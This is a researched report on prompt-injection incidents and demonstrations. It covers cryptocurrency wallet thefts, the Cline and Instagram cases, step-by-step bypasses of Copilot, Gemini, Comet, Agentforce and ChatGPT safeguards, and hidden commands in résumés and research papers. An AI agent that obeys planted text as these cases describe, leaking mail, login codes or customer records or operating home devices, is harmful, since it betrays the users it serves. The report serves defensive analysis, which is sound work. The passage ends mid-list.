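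About two weeks later, Bankr lost money again. BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached* reports that the company confirmed access to 14 wallets, halted transactions and promised to repay the affected users. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* (2026) estimates the loss at $170,000 or more and describes another Grok injection, which included Morse code.

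The evidence for that explanation is poor. The Merkle credits it to Yu Xian, a co-founder of the security company SlowMist, but in his post, which the article reproduces, he says in Chinese that the explanation came from Bankrbot's own reply. A bot built on a language model can produce a plausible cause for a theft without access to the facts, and earlier news about Grok would have made this one very plausible.

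The explanation also doesn't account for the losses from 14 other wallets. Under Bankr's rules, an X account controls only its own wallet, so a reply from Grok could empty only Grok's. An attacker would have needed another step, which nobody has described. The loss is confirmed, but the case fails the test unless Bankr publishes a fuller account of the cause.

The Instagram takeovers of spring 2026 affected far more people, 20,225 according to the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). Krebs on Security (2026) reports that instructions for tricking Meta's AI support assistant spread on Telegram, after which intruders briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force with pro-Iranian images. A person could ask the assistant to add a new email address to someone else's account and then receive the password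 reset there.

The intruders typed an ordinary request into a support chat and did not plant any text. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the attorney general of Nebraska, says that the AI tool "functioned as intended" and that a bug in separate code failed to check whether the email address belonged to the account. A web form with the same bug would have given access to the same accounts. Meta has an interest in clearing its AI product, but its explanation fits what Krebs describes, because the request needed no disguise or false authority.

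Sources disagree on whether two-factor authentication, a second login step such as a code sent to a phone, protected people. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* says that the attack bypassed it entirely. Meta says that intruders could log in only where the owner hadn't switched it on. Meta's version is better supported because the company has the login records and made its statement in a letter to a state attorney general, but no outsider has checked it.

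The Amazon Q case of 2025 also appears in lists of prompt injection attacks. The attacker put hostile instructions into Amazon's coding extension itself. They came with the product rather than from something it read while running, so the failure was in how Amazon controlled its code.

Published reports on assistants that read email or browse the web mostly describe researchers' demonstrations, or scam pages with no proven victim. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* covers one such scam, found by the security company Zscaler, in which hidden text contains instructions for AI agents to pay a small licence fee. The scammer's wallet had received some payments, but none matched the fee.

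### The harms compared

| Case | Damage | Role of planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Cline, January–February 2026 | Publishing keys stolen; about 4,000 downloads of an unauthorised release | Gave the attacker the first foothold (strongly inferred) |
| Grok's wallet, 4 May 2026 | $150,000–200,000 in cryptocurrency, of which about 80% came back | Caused the whole loss |
| Bankr's 14 wallets, May 2026 | $170,000 or more, with repayment promised | Unproven |
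| Instagram, April–May 2026 | Up to 20,225 accounts | None |

The confirmed harms are small by the standards of computer crime. If Bankr's figure for the amount returned is right, Grok's wallet permanently lost about $30,000 to $40,000. Cline's users got a program they hadn't asked for but could remove with one command, and Cline reports that no user data leaked. The case with the most victims in the table involved no planted text.

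The two confirmed attacks did different kinds of harm, and the sums of money don't capture the difference. The attack on Grok could take only what was in its wallet. The only secret that the Cline bot exposed directly was its key for using Claude, but the bot ran alongside a system that could send software to millions of computers. The harm stayed small largely because the attacker chose to install a harmless package. An attacker with the same access could have added a program that collects passwords, so the package's 4,000 downloads are a poor guide to how much damage the next attack of this type might do.

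### Why victims may not notice or report

Both confirmed attacks left public traces. GH Archive kept the planted title after it was deleted, and the transfer from Grok's wallet is recorded on a public ledger. Most assistants work in private, so when one follows an instruction planted in an email, only the victim has the records. The shortage of confirmed cases involving email is therefore weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

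The victim may not notice anything wrong either. An agent that obeys planted text uses its normal accounts and permissions, so its records show a routine payment or installation. The Cline attacker's issue was open for about five minutes and ended up labelled as a user's mistake. The tampering afterwards looked like a few failed overnight builds. Khan recognised it, having checked Cline's jobs regularly because he knew about the flaw.

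Small thefts are even harder to spot. The scammers behind the pages Zscaler found asked for between $1 and $5. Amit Banker, a research director at the company, suspects they chose such amounts to stay below fraud alerts and within the spending limits people set for their agents. Someone whose agent pays a $3 licence fee may never look at the charge, or may assume the agent needed the software.

Even a large company can miss misuse of its own AI tool for weeks. According to Meta's filing in Maine, the Instagram breach began on 17 April and the company discovered it 44 days later, on 31 May, the same day that Krebs says the method began to spread on Telegram. Meta missed the breach for that long even though the intruders were locking people out of their accounts.

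Companies that do notice have reasons to stay quiet or to reassure people too early. Cline left Khan's reports unanswered for more than five weeks and fixed the flaw only when he made it public. Two days later, it told him its users didn't need to do anything, while the stolen key still worked. Its later post-mortem is unusually frank, but by the time it appeared, the release was public and outside investigators had already published much of the story.

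The law requires companies to report only some of the harm. US states require them to notify people when certain kinds of personal data are exposed, which is why the Instagram figures are public. A recruiter whose assistant reveals a client's salary ceiling to a candidate, or a firm whose agent pays a fake fee, will often have no such duty and little reason to disclose the incident.

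## Security researchers' demonstrations on products in use

Because most assistants work in private, much of the public evidence about them comes from researchers' demonstrations. The demonstrations below, from 2025 and 2026, reached their targets through an email, calendar invitations, phone messages, a Reddit comment, a sales enquiry form and a web page. Most of the researchers work for companies that sell security products, and one group tested a product that competes directly with its employer's.

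### An email read by Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. In January 2025, Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found that a single email from a stranger could make Copilot leak this material. It named the attack EchoLeak. The paper *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim's account of it.

The employee doesn't have to open the email. At some later point the employee asks Copilot about work, and Copilot searches the mailbox and files for relevant text to add to its prompt. If the search picks up the stranger's email, the instructions in it enter the same prompt as the confidential documents. The attack then had to get past four defences:

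1. A classifier checked incoming text for prompt injection. Aim worded the email as a routine request to a human colleague, and the classifier let it through. The email also asked that the answer not mention it.
2. Copilot can't send email by itself, so the instructions had it write the most sensitive details into a web address in its answer. A filter removed outside links written in the usual chatbot notation, but missed a variant that puts the address at the bottom, like a footnote.
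3. A link leaks nothing until somebody clicks it. Aim therefore used the address of an image, which the chat window requests as soon as it displays the answer. The request delivers the details in the address to the server that is supposed to hold the image.
4. The browser loaded images only from approved sites. One of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address it received, so Aim routed the request through Teams.

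Aim called this a "zero-click" attack because the victim never clicks on anything the attacker sent. The victim does have to ask Copilot something that causes it to retrieve the email.

Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, calls EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Reddy and Gujral overstate its novelty when they describe it as the first known case of prompt injection used to extract data from a production AI system.

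Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and Aim published on 11 June. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) says there is no evidence of malicious use. Microsoft made the stronger claim that bad actors had not reached sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. Only Microsoft has the records to check this. EchoLeak is therefore a demonstration, although Reddy and Gujral call it a "real-world" exploit in the full title of their paper.

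### Calendar invitations read by Gemini

Google's Gemini can read a user's calendar and email, open apps on an Android phone and control devices in the home. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, sent their own accounts calendar invitations with instructions in the titles. Depending on the recipient's settings, Google Calendar may add a stranger's invitation automatically.

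Gemini divides its work among specialised agents, one for the calendar, one for Google Home and so on, and a central model decides which to call. Google had designed this arrangement to stop one agent from setting off another. Nassi and colleagues got around it with a delay:

1. The user asks Gemini about upcoming events.
2. The calendar agent passes the event titles, including the planted one, to the central model.
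3. The planted title contains an instruction to wait until the user says something like "thanks".
4. The user thanks Gemini, and the central model calls the Google Home agent as if the user had asked for it.

Calendar invitations containing instructions made Gemini turn on a boiler, switch on lights and open windows in the researchers' own homes. Other invitations made it delete an event, open a web page that revealed the phone's approximate location, and start a Zoom call that broadcast the user's video. The team also extracted the titles of six meetings by having Gemini put them in a web address and open it in the browser. They extracted the subject of an email in the same way, using instructions in another email's subject line.

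The paper lists 14 attack scenarios but describes no separate test for three of them. It bases the phishing scenario on a test in which Gemini recommended an investment and gave a link, relies on an earlier blog post for lasting disinformation, and describes a self-spreading email worm as something an attacker could build.

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. In a statement that it asked them to print, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded the attacks on video. Google also said that the report prompted a "high-priority effort" and that it had since added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and better detection of injected text. The paper describes no victims outside the researchers' own tests.

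### Phone messages read aloud

SafeBreach, the security company where Yair works, later tested those defences. Its *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes attacks that arrive as notifications from WhatsApp, Slack, text messaging or any other app that can alert a phone. The user asks Gemini to read the notifications aloud, as people often do while driving.

Gemini now refused every time the planted text told it to open a window when the user next said "yes" or "thanks", a delay that had worked before. But the window did open if Gemini asked whether to open it and the user said yes. SafeBreach's researcher inferred that Google's check compared Gemini's last message with the user's reply. The attack therefore needed Gemini to ask a question that the user would answer without understanding it.

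One method had Gemini ask about opening the window in Chinese, then ask in English whether that was all the user needed. Another relied on the voice assistant not reading out the text of certain links. The question about the window appeared on the screen while Gemini said aloud that there had been an error and asked if the user was still there. If the driver answered "yes", Google's check counted it as agreement to open the window.

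With this trick, SafeBreach again controlled home devices and started a Zoom video stream. It also made lasting changes, which the calendar attacks had failed to do. Gemini saved a false name for the user in its long-term memory and scheduled a task to read the user's recent messages every day at 8 p.m.

In another version, which didn't use the "yes" trick, the planted message made Gemini report a fake message from a real contact. Gemini used the first name it found among the waiting notifications, so the attacker didn't need to know anything about the victim's friends or colleagues.

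Part of the Zoom demonstration was staged. Gemini would open only web addresses that Google considered safe, so the attack used a safe address that redirected to Zoom. The researcher simulated this by changing the test phone's settings so that SafeBreach's address led to a local server instead of the company's real website. An actual attacker would need a website with a clean record, which SafeBreach argues is easy to get.

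SafeBreach reported all this on 17 August 2025. On 14 November, Google confirmed that improvements to its classifier, the software that looks for injected text, now stopped the attacks. SafeBreach's account, published on 3 June 2026, does not mention criminals using the method.

### A Reddit comment in the Comet browser

Comet is a web browser from the AI search company Perplexity, with an assistant that can open pages and fill in forms. Chaikin and Sahib tested the assistant for Brave, which was building a similar one for its own browser, and described the test in *Agentic Browser Security*. They hid instructions in a Reddit comment behind a spoiler tag, which conceals text until a reader clicks on it.

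The user opened the Reddit page and clicked the button to summarise it. Comet's assistant then did the rest:

- It opened the user's Perplexity account page and copied the email address.
- It asked Perplexity to send a one-time login code to that address.
- It opened Gmail, where the user was already logged in, and read the code.
- It posted the email address and the code as a reply to the original comment.

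With those two items the attacker could take over the Perplexity account, and so could anyone else who saw the reply in time.

Browsers have long prevented a page on one site from reading a user's data on another. That protection didn't stop the attack, because the assistant moved between sites as the user does, with the user's logins. The attacker also didn't need to control a website, since anyone can comment on Reddit.

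In their demonstration on the Comet browser, Chaikin and Sahib obtained one email address and one login code. They discuss bank accounts only as something an attacker might reach, and they describe no real victim. SQ Magazine's *Comet Browser Security Flaw Exposed User Data*, however, says that the flaw let attackers steal passwords and banking data.

Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025. Perplexity had a first fix in place two days later, but Brave found it incomplete the next day. A test on 13 August suggested that the problem was gone, and Brave published a week later. SQ Magazine reports that Perplexity confirmed it had fixed the issue. Brave later added a note to its post saying that further tests showed Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped "the kind of attack described here". Both statements may be partly right, since a fix can block one version of an attack and leave others open.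 Brave has a commercial interest in Comet's reputation, but it also published the dates on which Perplexity's fixes seemed to work.

In a later post, *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib reported more flaws in Comet and other AI browsers and called indirect prompt injection a problem for the whole category.

### An enquiry form in Salesforce

Many companies have a website form where potential customers can leave their details and describe what they want. Salesforce's version, Web-to-Lead, stores each entry with the customer records of the company using it. AI agents built on Salesforce's Agentforce platform can then work on those records for the sales staff.

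In an attack it named ForcedLeak, the security company Noma planted instructions in the description field of a form. According to Nudge Security's *ForcedLeak indirect prompt injection in Salesforce Agentforce* (2025), Salesforce's Agentforce followed the instructions later, while an employee was using the agent for normal work. The attacker didn't need an account with the employee's company or any contact with the employee.

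The agent put customer data into an image request, much as Copilot had. Salesforce also limited where such requests could go, but the registration of one domain on its approved list had lapsed. Noma registered the domain for about $5, according to Particle.news' *Salesforce Patches 'ForcedLeak' in Agentforce After Researchers Expose AI-Driven Data Leak Risk*.

The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025) dates Noma's report to 28 July 2025 and says the flaw exposed any organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on. Nobody has established whether an attacker used the flaw before Salesforce fixed it. Salesforce took back the lapsed domain and, by 8 September, had begun enforcing a list of trusted addresses. It told Salesforce Ben, a news site about its products, that the patches stop agents from sending output to untrusted addresses, but did not say whether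 an agent would still obey text in a form.

ForcedLeak is the closest of these cases to recruiting because an online job application form also lets strangers write into a database, and an AI agent may later read the entry alongside other people's records.

### A web page summarised by ChatGPT

*ChatGPhish*, published by the security company Permiso on 29 May 2026, shows how a web page can put a fake security warning into ChatGPT's answer. Permiso added a few lines to a software project's description on GitHub. The lines specified that any summary of the page should start normally and end with a notice about the user's account.

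The user opened the page in Firefox and chose the menu option to have ChatGPT summarise it. ChatGPT wrote an accurate summary, followed by a notice, with a link, that someone had added a new device to the account. Nothing in the answer showed that the notice came from the page. Permiso got the same result with a page on its own website, and says the fault is in how ChatGPT displays the answer, not in Firefox.

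In another version, the notice contained a QR code. A victim who scanned it with a phone would bypass any protection on the computer that checks where a link goes.

ChatGPT's chat window also fetched images from the attacker's server automatically, as Copilot's had. This revealed the user's IP address, browser type and when ChatGPT answered. An attacker who runs the web page would already have most of this, because any website receives its visitors' IP addresses and browser details. The leak matters more on a page hosted by another site, such as GitHub, where the attacker wouldn't normally see who visits.

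Permiso's ChatGPhish demonstration shows that an attacker can give a phishing message the credibility of ChatGPT. It does not extract emails or files. The victim would lose a password only by following the link and typing the password into the attacker's site, and the demonstration stops before that point. It does not show how many people would be deceived.

Permiso first reported the problem on 29 April 2026. OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce the problem from the details given, and later marked a fuller report as a duplicate of one it already had. CloudEagle says in *ChatGPhish* (2026) that The Register independently reproduced the behaviour on the day of publication. eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* concluded from Permiso's timeline that OpenAI had apparently not fixed the problem.

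### Success rates and real victims

A recording of one successful attack proves that a product on sale could be made to act on a stranger's text, and the vendors' repairs support this. The recording doesn't show how often the attack works, and Brave, Permiso and SafeBreach don't say how many attempts each success took.

Nassi and colleagues rate most of their attacks as "very likely", which sounds like an answer but isn't. Their score averages six factors:

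- the equipment required
- the attacker's expertise
- how often an opportunity arises
- what the attacker must know beforehand
- the time needed to prepare
- what the user has to do

None of these measures how often Gemini obeys. An attack that worked once in 50 attempts would get the same score as one that always worked. The paper's headline figure, that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, depends on this score. (Its own list puts 10 of the 14 threats in that range, which is 71%.)

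Researchers also work under easier conditions than most attackers. They know which question the user will ask and when. A test account may contain little besides the planted message, while a busy mailbox contains thousands of others that could crowd it out. According to *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a later analysis of the calendar attack, a query about the calendar isn't guaranteed to activate the planted title.

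Criminals, however, may not need a reliable attack, because sending another invitation takes almost no effort. If one in a hundred worked, an attacker who sent 10,000 would succeed against 100 people. The attack would therefore be worth trying even at a success rate low enough to keep any one user fairly safe.

There is little evidence that anyone has tried these particular attacks. Microsoft says nobody tried EchoLeak. Researchers who demonstrated attacks on Gemini, Comet and ChatGPT report no real victims, but they had access only to their own accounts, so they could not have found any. Most of the vendors fixed the flaws before the research was published, so criminals could not copy the published methods while they still worked.

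### Untrusted text, private access and a way out

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination that makes these attacks possible: a system has access to private data, reads text that an attacker can influence, and can send data out. The EchoLeak, Comet and ForcedLeak cases all involved these three conditions.

The Gemini attacks fit only a slightly wider version of this pattern. Opening a window sends no data anywhere, so private access has to include the power to do things as well as access to information, and the way out has to include actions. ChatGPhish fits least well. ChatGPT had a way to send data out, but the attack took little data from it and relied on the user to hand over the rest.

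| Product | Untrusted text | Private data or power | Way to send or act | Reported; repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Work email and files | Image request through Teams | January 2025; May 2025 |
| Gemini, calendar | Title of an invitation | Meetings, email subjects, home devices, camera | Browser, Google Home, Zoom | February 2025; by June 2025 |
| Gemini, messages | Phone notification | Home devices, camera, saved memory | Google Home, Zoom, scheduled tasks | August 2025; November 2025 |
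| Comet | Reddit comment | The user's logged-in accounts | Public reply on Reddit | July 2025; in part, August 2025 |
| Salesforce Agentforce | Enquiry form | Customer records | Image request to a lapsed domain | July 2025; September 2025 |
| ChatGPT | Web page | IP address and browser details | Links and images in the answer | April 2026; no fix apparent by the end of May 2026 |

A feature that looks harmless can let an assistant leak data. Copilot and Agentforce, for example, could send data to a stranger by displaying an image.

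### What the repairs changed

Willison argues that the only reliable defence is to remove one of the three parts, and that the ability to send data out is usually the easiest to remove. He rejects defences that catch 99% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one succeeds.

Google relied heavily on detection. SafeBreach reported a way past Gemini's new defences less than two months after Google's statement about them, which supports Willison's objection. Nassi and colleagues had estimated that getting past a full set of defences would take months of work, a cluster of specialised processors and considerable expertise in AI. Google's defences differed from that set, but SafeBreach got past them by trial and error, using a sentence of Chinese and a link. Google again responded with a better classifier.

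The paper also proposes a defence that doesn't depend on recognising hostile text. The assistant would decide what to do twice, once with the outside material and once without it, and ask the user to confirm if the results differed. For example, a request to list the day's meetings should never make the assistant open a window, however a meeting invitation is worded. But outside material often should change what an assistant does, so users would see many needless questions and might learn to approve them without reading.

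Salesforce blocked the route by which data could leak. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft began removing footnote-style links and embedded images from outside material, and reportedly let customers restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. Customers who use that option reduce their risk but lose some useful answers.

Limiting where an assistant can send data works only if every approved destination is safe. In three of the demonstrations, the software compared a name with a list, and the attacker found a listed name that led somewhere else. Microsoft's list contained a Teams service that would fetch any address, Salesforce's contained a domain that anybody could buy, and Google's check accepted an address that redirected to Zoom.

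Microsoft may since have had the same problem again. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* describes a flaw, CVE-2026-42824, that became public in June 2026. This time the planted text was inside a link. If an employee clicked the link, Copilot could treat the text as an instruction, search for data the employee was allowed to see, and put that data into outgoing requests. ThaiCERT says that this too was a research demonstration, that Microsoft has fixed the flaw on its servers, and that nobody has reported real attacks. It advises administrators to look for unusual connections to the image service of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which suggests that the data left through another address Microsoft trusted because it owned the address.

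## Hidden text counted in résumés and research papers

Researchers who demonstrate an attack plant the text themselves, so their work can't show how often strangers do it. Other researchers have searched résumés and research papers for planted text and counted what they found. These counts, like crawls of the web, establish only that someone planted the text. Evidence that AI systems obey it comes from a machine-learning conference that hid instructions in every paper it sent to reviewers in 2026 and caught hundreds of reviewers pasting in a chatbot's reply.

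### The hireEZ résumés

Zhang and colleagues examined 196,682 résumés from the recruiting company hireEZ, with names and contact details removed. The résumés came in two sets:

- The Applicant Match set has 83,277 résumés from a product that matches candidates to jobs, about 5,000 for each month from July 2024 to November 2025.
- The ATS set has 113,405 résumés from several suppliers of applicant-tracking systems, the software in which employers store applications. It runs from July 2019 to December 2025, so it begins more than three years before ChatGPT.

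The team built two detectors. The first, the Hybrid Cascade Detector, starts by measuring each piece of text in the PDF. It flags letters smaller than 4 points, colours very close to the background, areas that look almost uniform when drawn on screen, and text that leaves almost no ink on the page. About 2% of résumés contain flagged text. An LLM then reads only the flagged passages and discards those caused by accidental formatting.

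The second detector, the Visual Discrepancy Analyzer, gives an image-reading model a picture of every page and the text that software extracts from the file. The model looks for words that are in the text but not in the picture. This can catch hiding methods that the rules don't cover, but it takes about 25 seconds per résumé, compared with 1.35 for the rule-based detector, and costs 134 times as much. Zhang and colleagues therefore used the rule-based detector for the full count.

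### Checking the detectors by hand

Both detectors produced a result for 62,029 résumés in the Applicant Match set. The image-based detector timed out on many of the others, mostly very long ones. The team then checked samples by hand for text that was actually in the file, invisible or nearly so, and apparently meant to influence screening software.

| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Confirmed |
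|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Rule-based only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Image-based only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

These samples give an estimate of the rule-based detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. It flagged 517 + 276 = 793 résumés. If all of the first group and 60% of the second were real, 517 + 276 × 0.6 = 682.6 of the alarms were correct, or 86.1%. The same calculation gives the image-based detector 558 correct alarms out of 602, or 92.7%.

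Most of the rule-based detector's false alarms came from decoration in a background colour, fragments of watermarks left by conversion software, and oddly formatted headers and footers. The image-based detector sometimes flagged visible text as hidden, a mistake such models tend to make with long documents.

The rule-based detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1% of the two sets combined. It flagged 993 in the Applicant Match set (1.19%) and 1,037 in the ATS set (0.91%).

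Zhang and colleagues call this a conservative lower bound because the detector may have missed some cases, but the 2,030 also include false alarms. At 86.1% precision, about 1,750 would be real, or 0.9% of all the résumés. The figure is a lower bound only if the missed cases outnumber the false alarms, and the hand checks can't show whether they do. Finding no missed cases in 100 unflagged résumés is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3%, or some 1,800 of the 61,151. "About 1%" is a fair summary, but the checks don't support Duke University's "at least 1%".

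The results also come from a single company, which has built both detectors into its products. One author works there, and another was its chief AI scientist while the data was collected. The team has published the code but can't release the résumés, so outsiders can test the detectors only on other documents and can't repeat the count.

### How many résumés contained commands

Very few of the flagged résumés told an AI system to do anything. An LLM sorted the hidden passages into instruction injection and data injection, and data injection made up 90.5% of the flagged résumés in the Applicant Match set and 95.7% in the ATS set. The remaining shares give the number with explicit instructions:

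- Applicant Match: 9.5% of 993 is about 94.
- ATS: 4.3% of 1,037 is about 45.

That makes about 139 résumés out of 196,682, or one in 1,400. Duke University's summary nevertheless opens by describing the whole 1% as containing "concealed instructions". The law firm Alston & Bird goes further, writing that job applicants "routinely" submit résumés with hidden commands. If one in 1,400 is typical, an employer with 200 applicants per job would receive such a résumé for about one in seven openings.

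About 60% of the commands combined several techniques, such as telling the AI to ignore its earlier instructions and supplying the verdict it should give. Another 28% were bare requests such as "Hire Me". A few imitated the end of the screening process by claiming that the candidate had already been approved for the next step. The team found none of the computer-generated strings of apparent gibberish that researchers use to steer a particular model. The applicants wrote in ordinary English, often using phrases that have circulated online for years.

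Applicants most often hid skills. They also hid descriptions of past work, certificates, and the employer's job requirements copied word for word. Copying the requirements makes sense if software scores a résumé by its overlap with the job advertisement.

Differences between groups of applicants were small. In the Applicant Match set, the detector flagged 1.26% of applicants with a master's degree and 1.07% of those with only a bachelor's. Applicants with doctorates had the lowest rate, about 0.6% in both sets, but that figure is based on seven flagged résumés in one set and five in the other. Technology workers accounted for the most cases because so many of them applied, and their rate was close to average.

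### Whether hidden keywords are prompt injection

People were hiding keywords long before LLMs existed. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, traces white-on-white text to search engine optimisation, the practice of getting web pages to rank higher. Applicants used the same trick in the oldest résumés in the ATS set, from 2019, hiding skills and job-related text that conventional keyword searches would pick up. Zhang and colleagues count this as prompt injection because the applicants deliberately hid text relevant to hiring.

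There are practical reasons for doing so. The same detector catches a list of programming languages hidden in a résumé in 2019 and one hidden in 2025, and both applicants hid the list for the same reason. The 2019 résumé may also now mislead an LLM if the employer has since connected one to its résumé database.

A résumé written in 2019 could not have been an attack on an LLM screener. Hidden commands and hidden lists of skills also exploit different weaknesses. A model that follows the command "rate this candidate 10/10" is treating a stranger's text as an instruction, which no competent recruiter would do. Accepting a hidden list of skills is not the same mistake, because a recruiter who received the same extracted text, with no sign that part of it had been invisible, would accept it too. The hidden claims may be true, since an applicant can hide skills that he has but couldn't fit on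 the page.

The narrower meaning of "prompt injection" is better for most purposes. About one résumé in 100 contains text hidden from human readers, apparently to influence software, and one in 1,400 contains an order to an AI system. Only the second figure indicates how many applicants are trying to exploit the weakness that gave prompt injection its name.

The ATS set also gives a baseline from before ChatGPT. The detector flagged 0.6% to 0.8% of résumés in each half-year from late 2019 to the end of 2023, so most of the 1% would probably have been flagged even without LLMs.

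Hidden commands seem to be a newer practice. They appear in about one in 900 résumés in the Applicant Match set, which begins in mid-2024, and one in 2,500 in the ATS set, which goes back to 2019. The two sets draw on different applicants, so time may not explain all of the threefold difference.

The distinction also affects which defences work. Zhang and colleagues tested three general-purpose prompt injection detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained confirmed hidden text. PromptArmor found seven of the 100 and PromptGuard found five, since most of the hidden text contained no commands to detect. DataSentinel found 87 but flagged nearly every résumé. A hidden list of skills reads like any other, so detecting it requires comparing the résumé's text with the visible page.

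### The "sevenfold" rise

Duke University reports that the practice has increased considerably since ChatGPT's release in 2022, "as the numbers rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025". But in the study, the share of flagged résumés fell from about 1.5% to about 1.0% over those months.

The number of flagged résumés could rise sevenfold while the detection rate fell by a third because hireEZ was receiving more applications. Zhang and colleagues estimated the number flagged by multiplying each month's detection rate by the total number of résumés the product had received, so that total must have grown about tenfold (7 ÷ 0.67 = 10.5). The average applicant had become less likely to hide text.

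The monthly rates are also noisy. In a month with 5,000 résumés, a 1% rate is only 50 people, and chance alone could move it by 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points either way. But the ATS set shows the same fall over longer periods. Its rate jumped to about 1.2% in 2024, then dropped to 0.67% in the second half of 2025, back within its pre-2024 range. According to the paper's abstract, prevalence has "increased noticeably over the past one to two years", which describes the 2024 jump but omits the fall that followed.

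Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the jump and that fear of getting caught caused the fall. They didn't test either explanation. Applicants may also have switched to ways of hiding text that the detector misses, which would produce the same fall in the data.

For a company that has to check applications, the number of suspicious résumés matters more than the rate, since ten times as many applications means more suspicious ones to review even when the rate falls. Neil Gong, one of the authors, told Duke that he was surprised by "how quickly the tactic is spreading", but the rates don't show it spreading quickly.

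### No test of hiring outcomes

The study did not test whether hidden text got anyone an interview or a job, because the résumé data did not include employers' decisions and attacking a working hiring system could have harmed real applicants.

The study also does not show how many of the 2,030 résumés reached an LLM. According to Duke University, a person makes every final screening decision at hireEZ, so even a successful injection there would have had to get past a recruiter.

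Gong also told Duke that a few years ago these attacks "would have been completely effective". The résumé count contains no evidence for this. Controlled experiments have tested whether hidden résumé text changes an LLM's scores, but researchers inserted that text themselves, so the results can't show what happened to these applicants.

### Hidden prompts in research papers

Scientific journals and conferences ask other researchers to review each paper before accepting it. Reviewing is slow, usually unpaid work, and some reviewers hand it to a chatbot. A few authors have tried to exploit this.

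In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in papers on arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, often before formal review. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for the phrases involved and found 18 such papers, one more than the newspaper had. The text was white or microscopic, and it came in four types:

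- Ten papers asked for a positive review, and two of these also asked the AI not to mention any negatives.
- Three asked the AI to recommend acceptance, and supplied the reasons.
- Two combined these requests.
- Three gave an outline for the whole review, with strengths to praise and a list of trivial weaknesses to mention so that the review would look balanced.

The outline was the most carefully designed, because a review with no criticism at all might make an editor suspicious.

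Seven of the 18 papers used exactly the same words, and Lin infers that authors were copying from one another. Lin's search for known phrases would miss new wording, as well as text that authors sent to a journal but removed before posting the paper publicly. Lin found nothing on four other preprint sites, or in published papers through Google Scholar, but calls the 18 a lower bound. No percentage can be calculated from these papers because nobody searched a random sample, as Zhang and colleagues did with résumés.

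### Whether the authors were setting traps

Some authors said they were trying to catch lazy reviewers. They argued that if a journal bans AI reviews, a hidden prompt affects only reviewers who break the rule. But one author planned to withdraw the paper.

Lin rejects the defence because every prompt favoured the author. Someone setting a trap could have asked for a review of a different paper, which would expose the reviewer without improving the author's chances.

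*LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, includes an interview with an author who had hidden a prompt. The interviewer raised this objection and suggested asking for a risotto recipe instead. The author replied that a reviewer would notice a recipe and easily work around the trap, so the prompt had to be sneaky. That is a reasonable answer about recipes, but a neutral prompt can also be hard to notice. The blog mentions one that makes the AI include a made-up citation, which a careless reviewer would leave in. The author admitted that, in hindsight, a neutral prompt would have carried less risk of rejection.

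### Whether the prompts changed any reviews

Nobody has shown that any of the 18 prompts changed a real review. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one of them and found no clear effect. The LLM's review included negatives even though the prompt asked it to leave them out. The review was positive and gave a very high rating, but so did the review of the same paper without the hidden text.

Lin found that hidden prompts had no effect when the user explicitly asked the AI for criticism, but cites an experiment by other researchers in which injected text raised the average review score from 5.34 to 7.99. The effect seems to depend a lot on the wording of the injected text and on what the reviewer asks for.

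Authors may be able to get better AI reviews without hiding any text, by rewriting their papers in ways that hidden-text detectors would not detect. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a study in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI review scores by an average of 0.45 points.

LLMs may read such prompts more often in future. Lin notes that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence began giving every paper at its 2026 conference an AI-generated review alongside the human ones. Authors who submit there know that an LLM will read their papers. The AI reviews give no scores and humans decide on acceptance, which limits how much a hidden prompt could help a paper.

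### How ICML caught its reviewers

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used hidden text against reviewers in 2026. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), a post by the organisers on the conference's blog, describes how they did it and what they found.

ICML had two policies on reviewers' use of LLMs. Policy A banned LLMs entirely, while Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review. ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* says the organisers designed the system after two surveys of past reviewers. Nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had to follow Policy A, so every reviewer under the ban had agreed to it.

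The check worked in four steps:

1. The organisers compiled a list of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper.
2. They added an instruction to the paper's PDF, invisible to a human reader, telling any LLM to include those two phrases in its review.
3. They searched the reviews written under Policy A for the phrases assigned to each paper.
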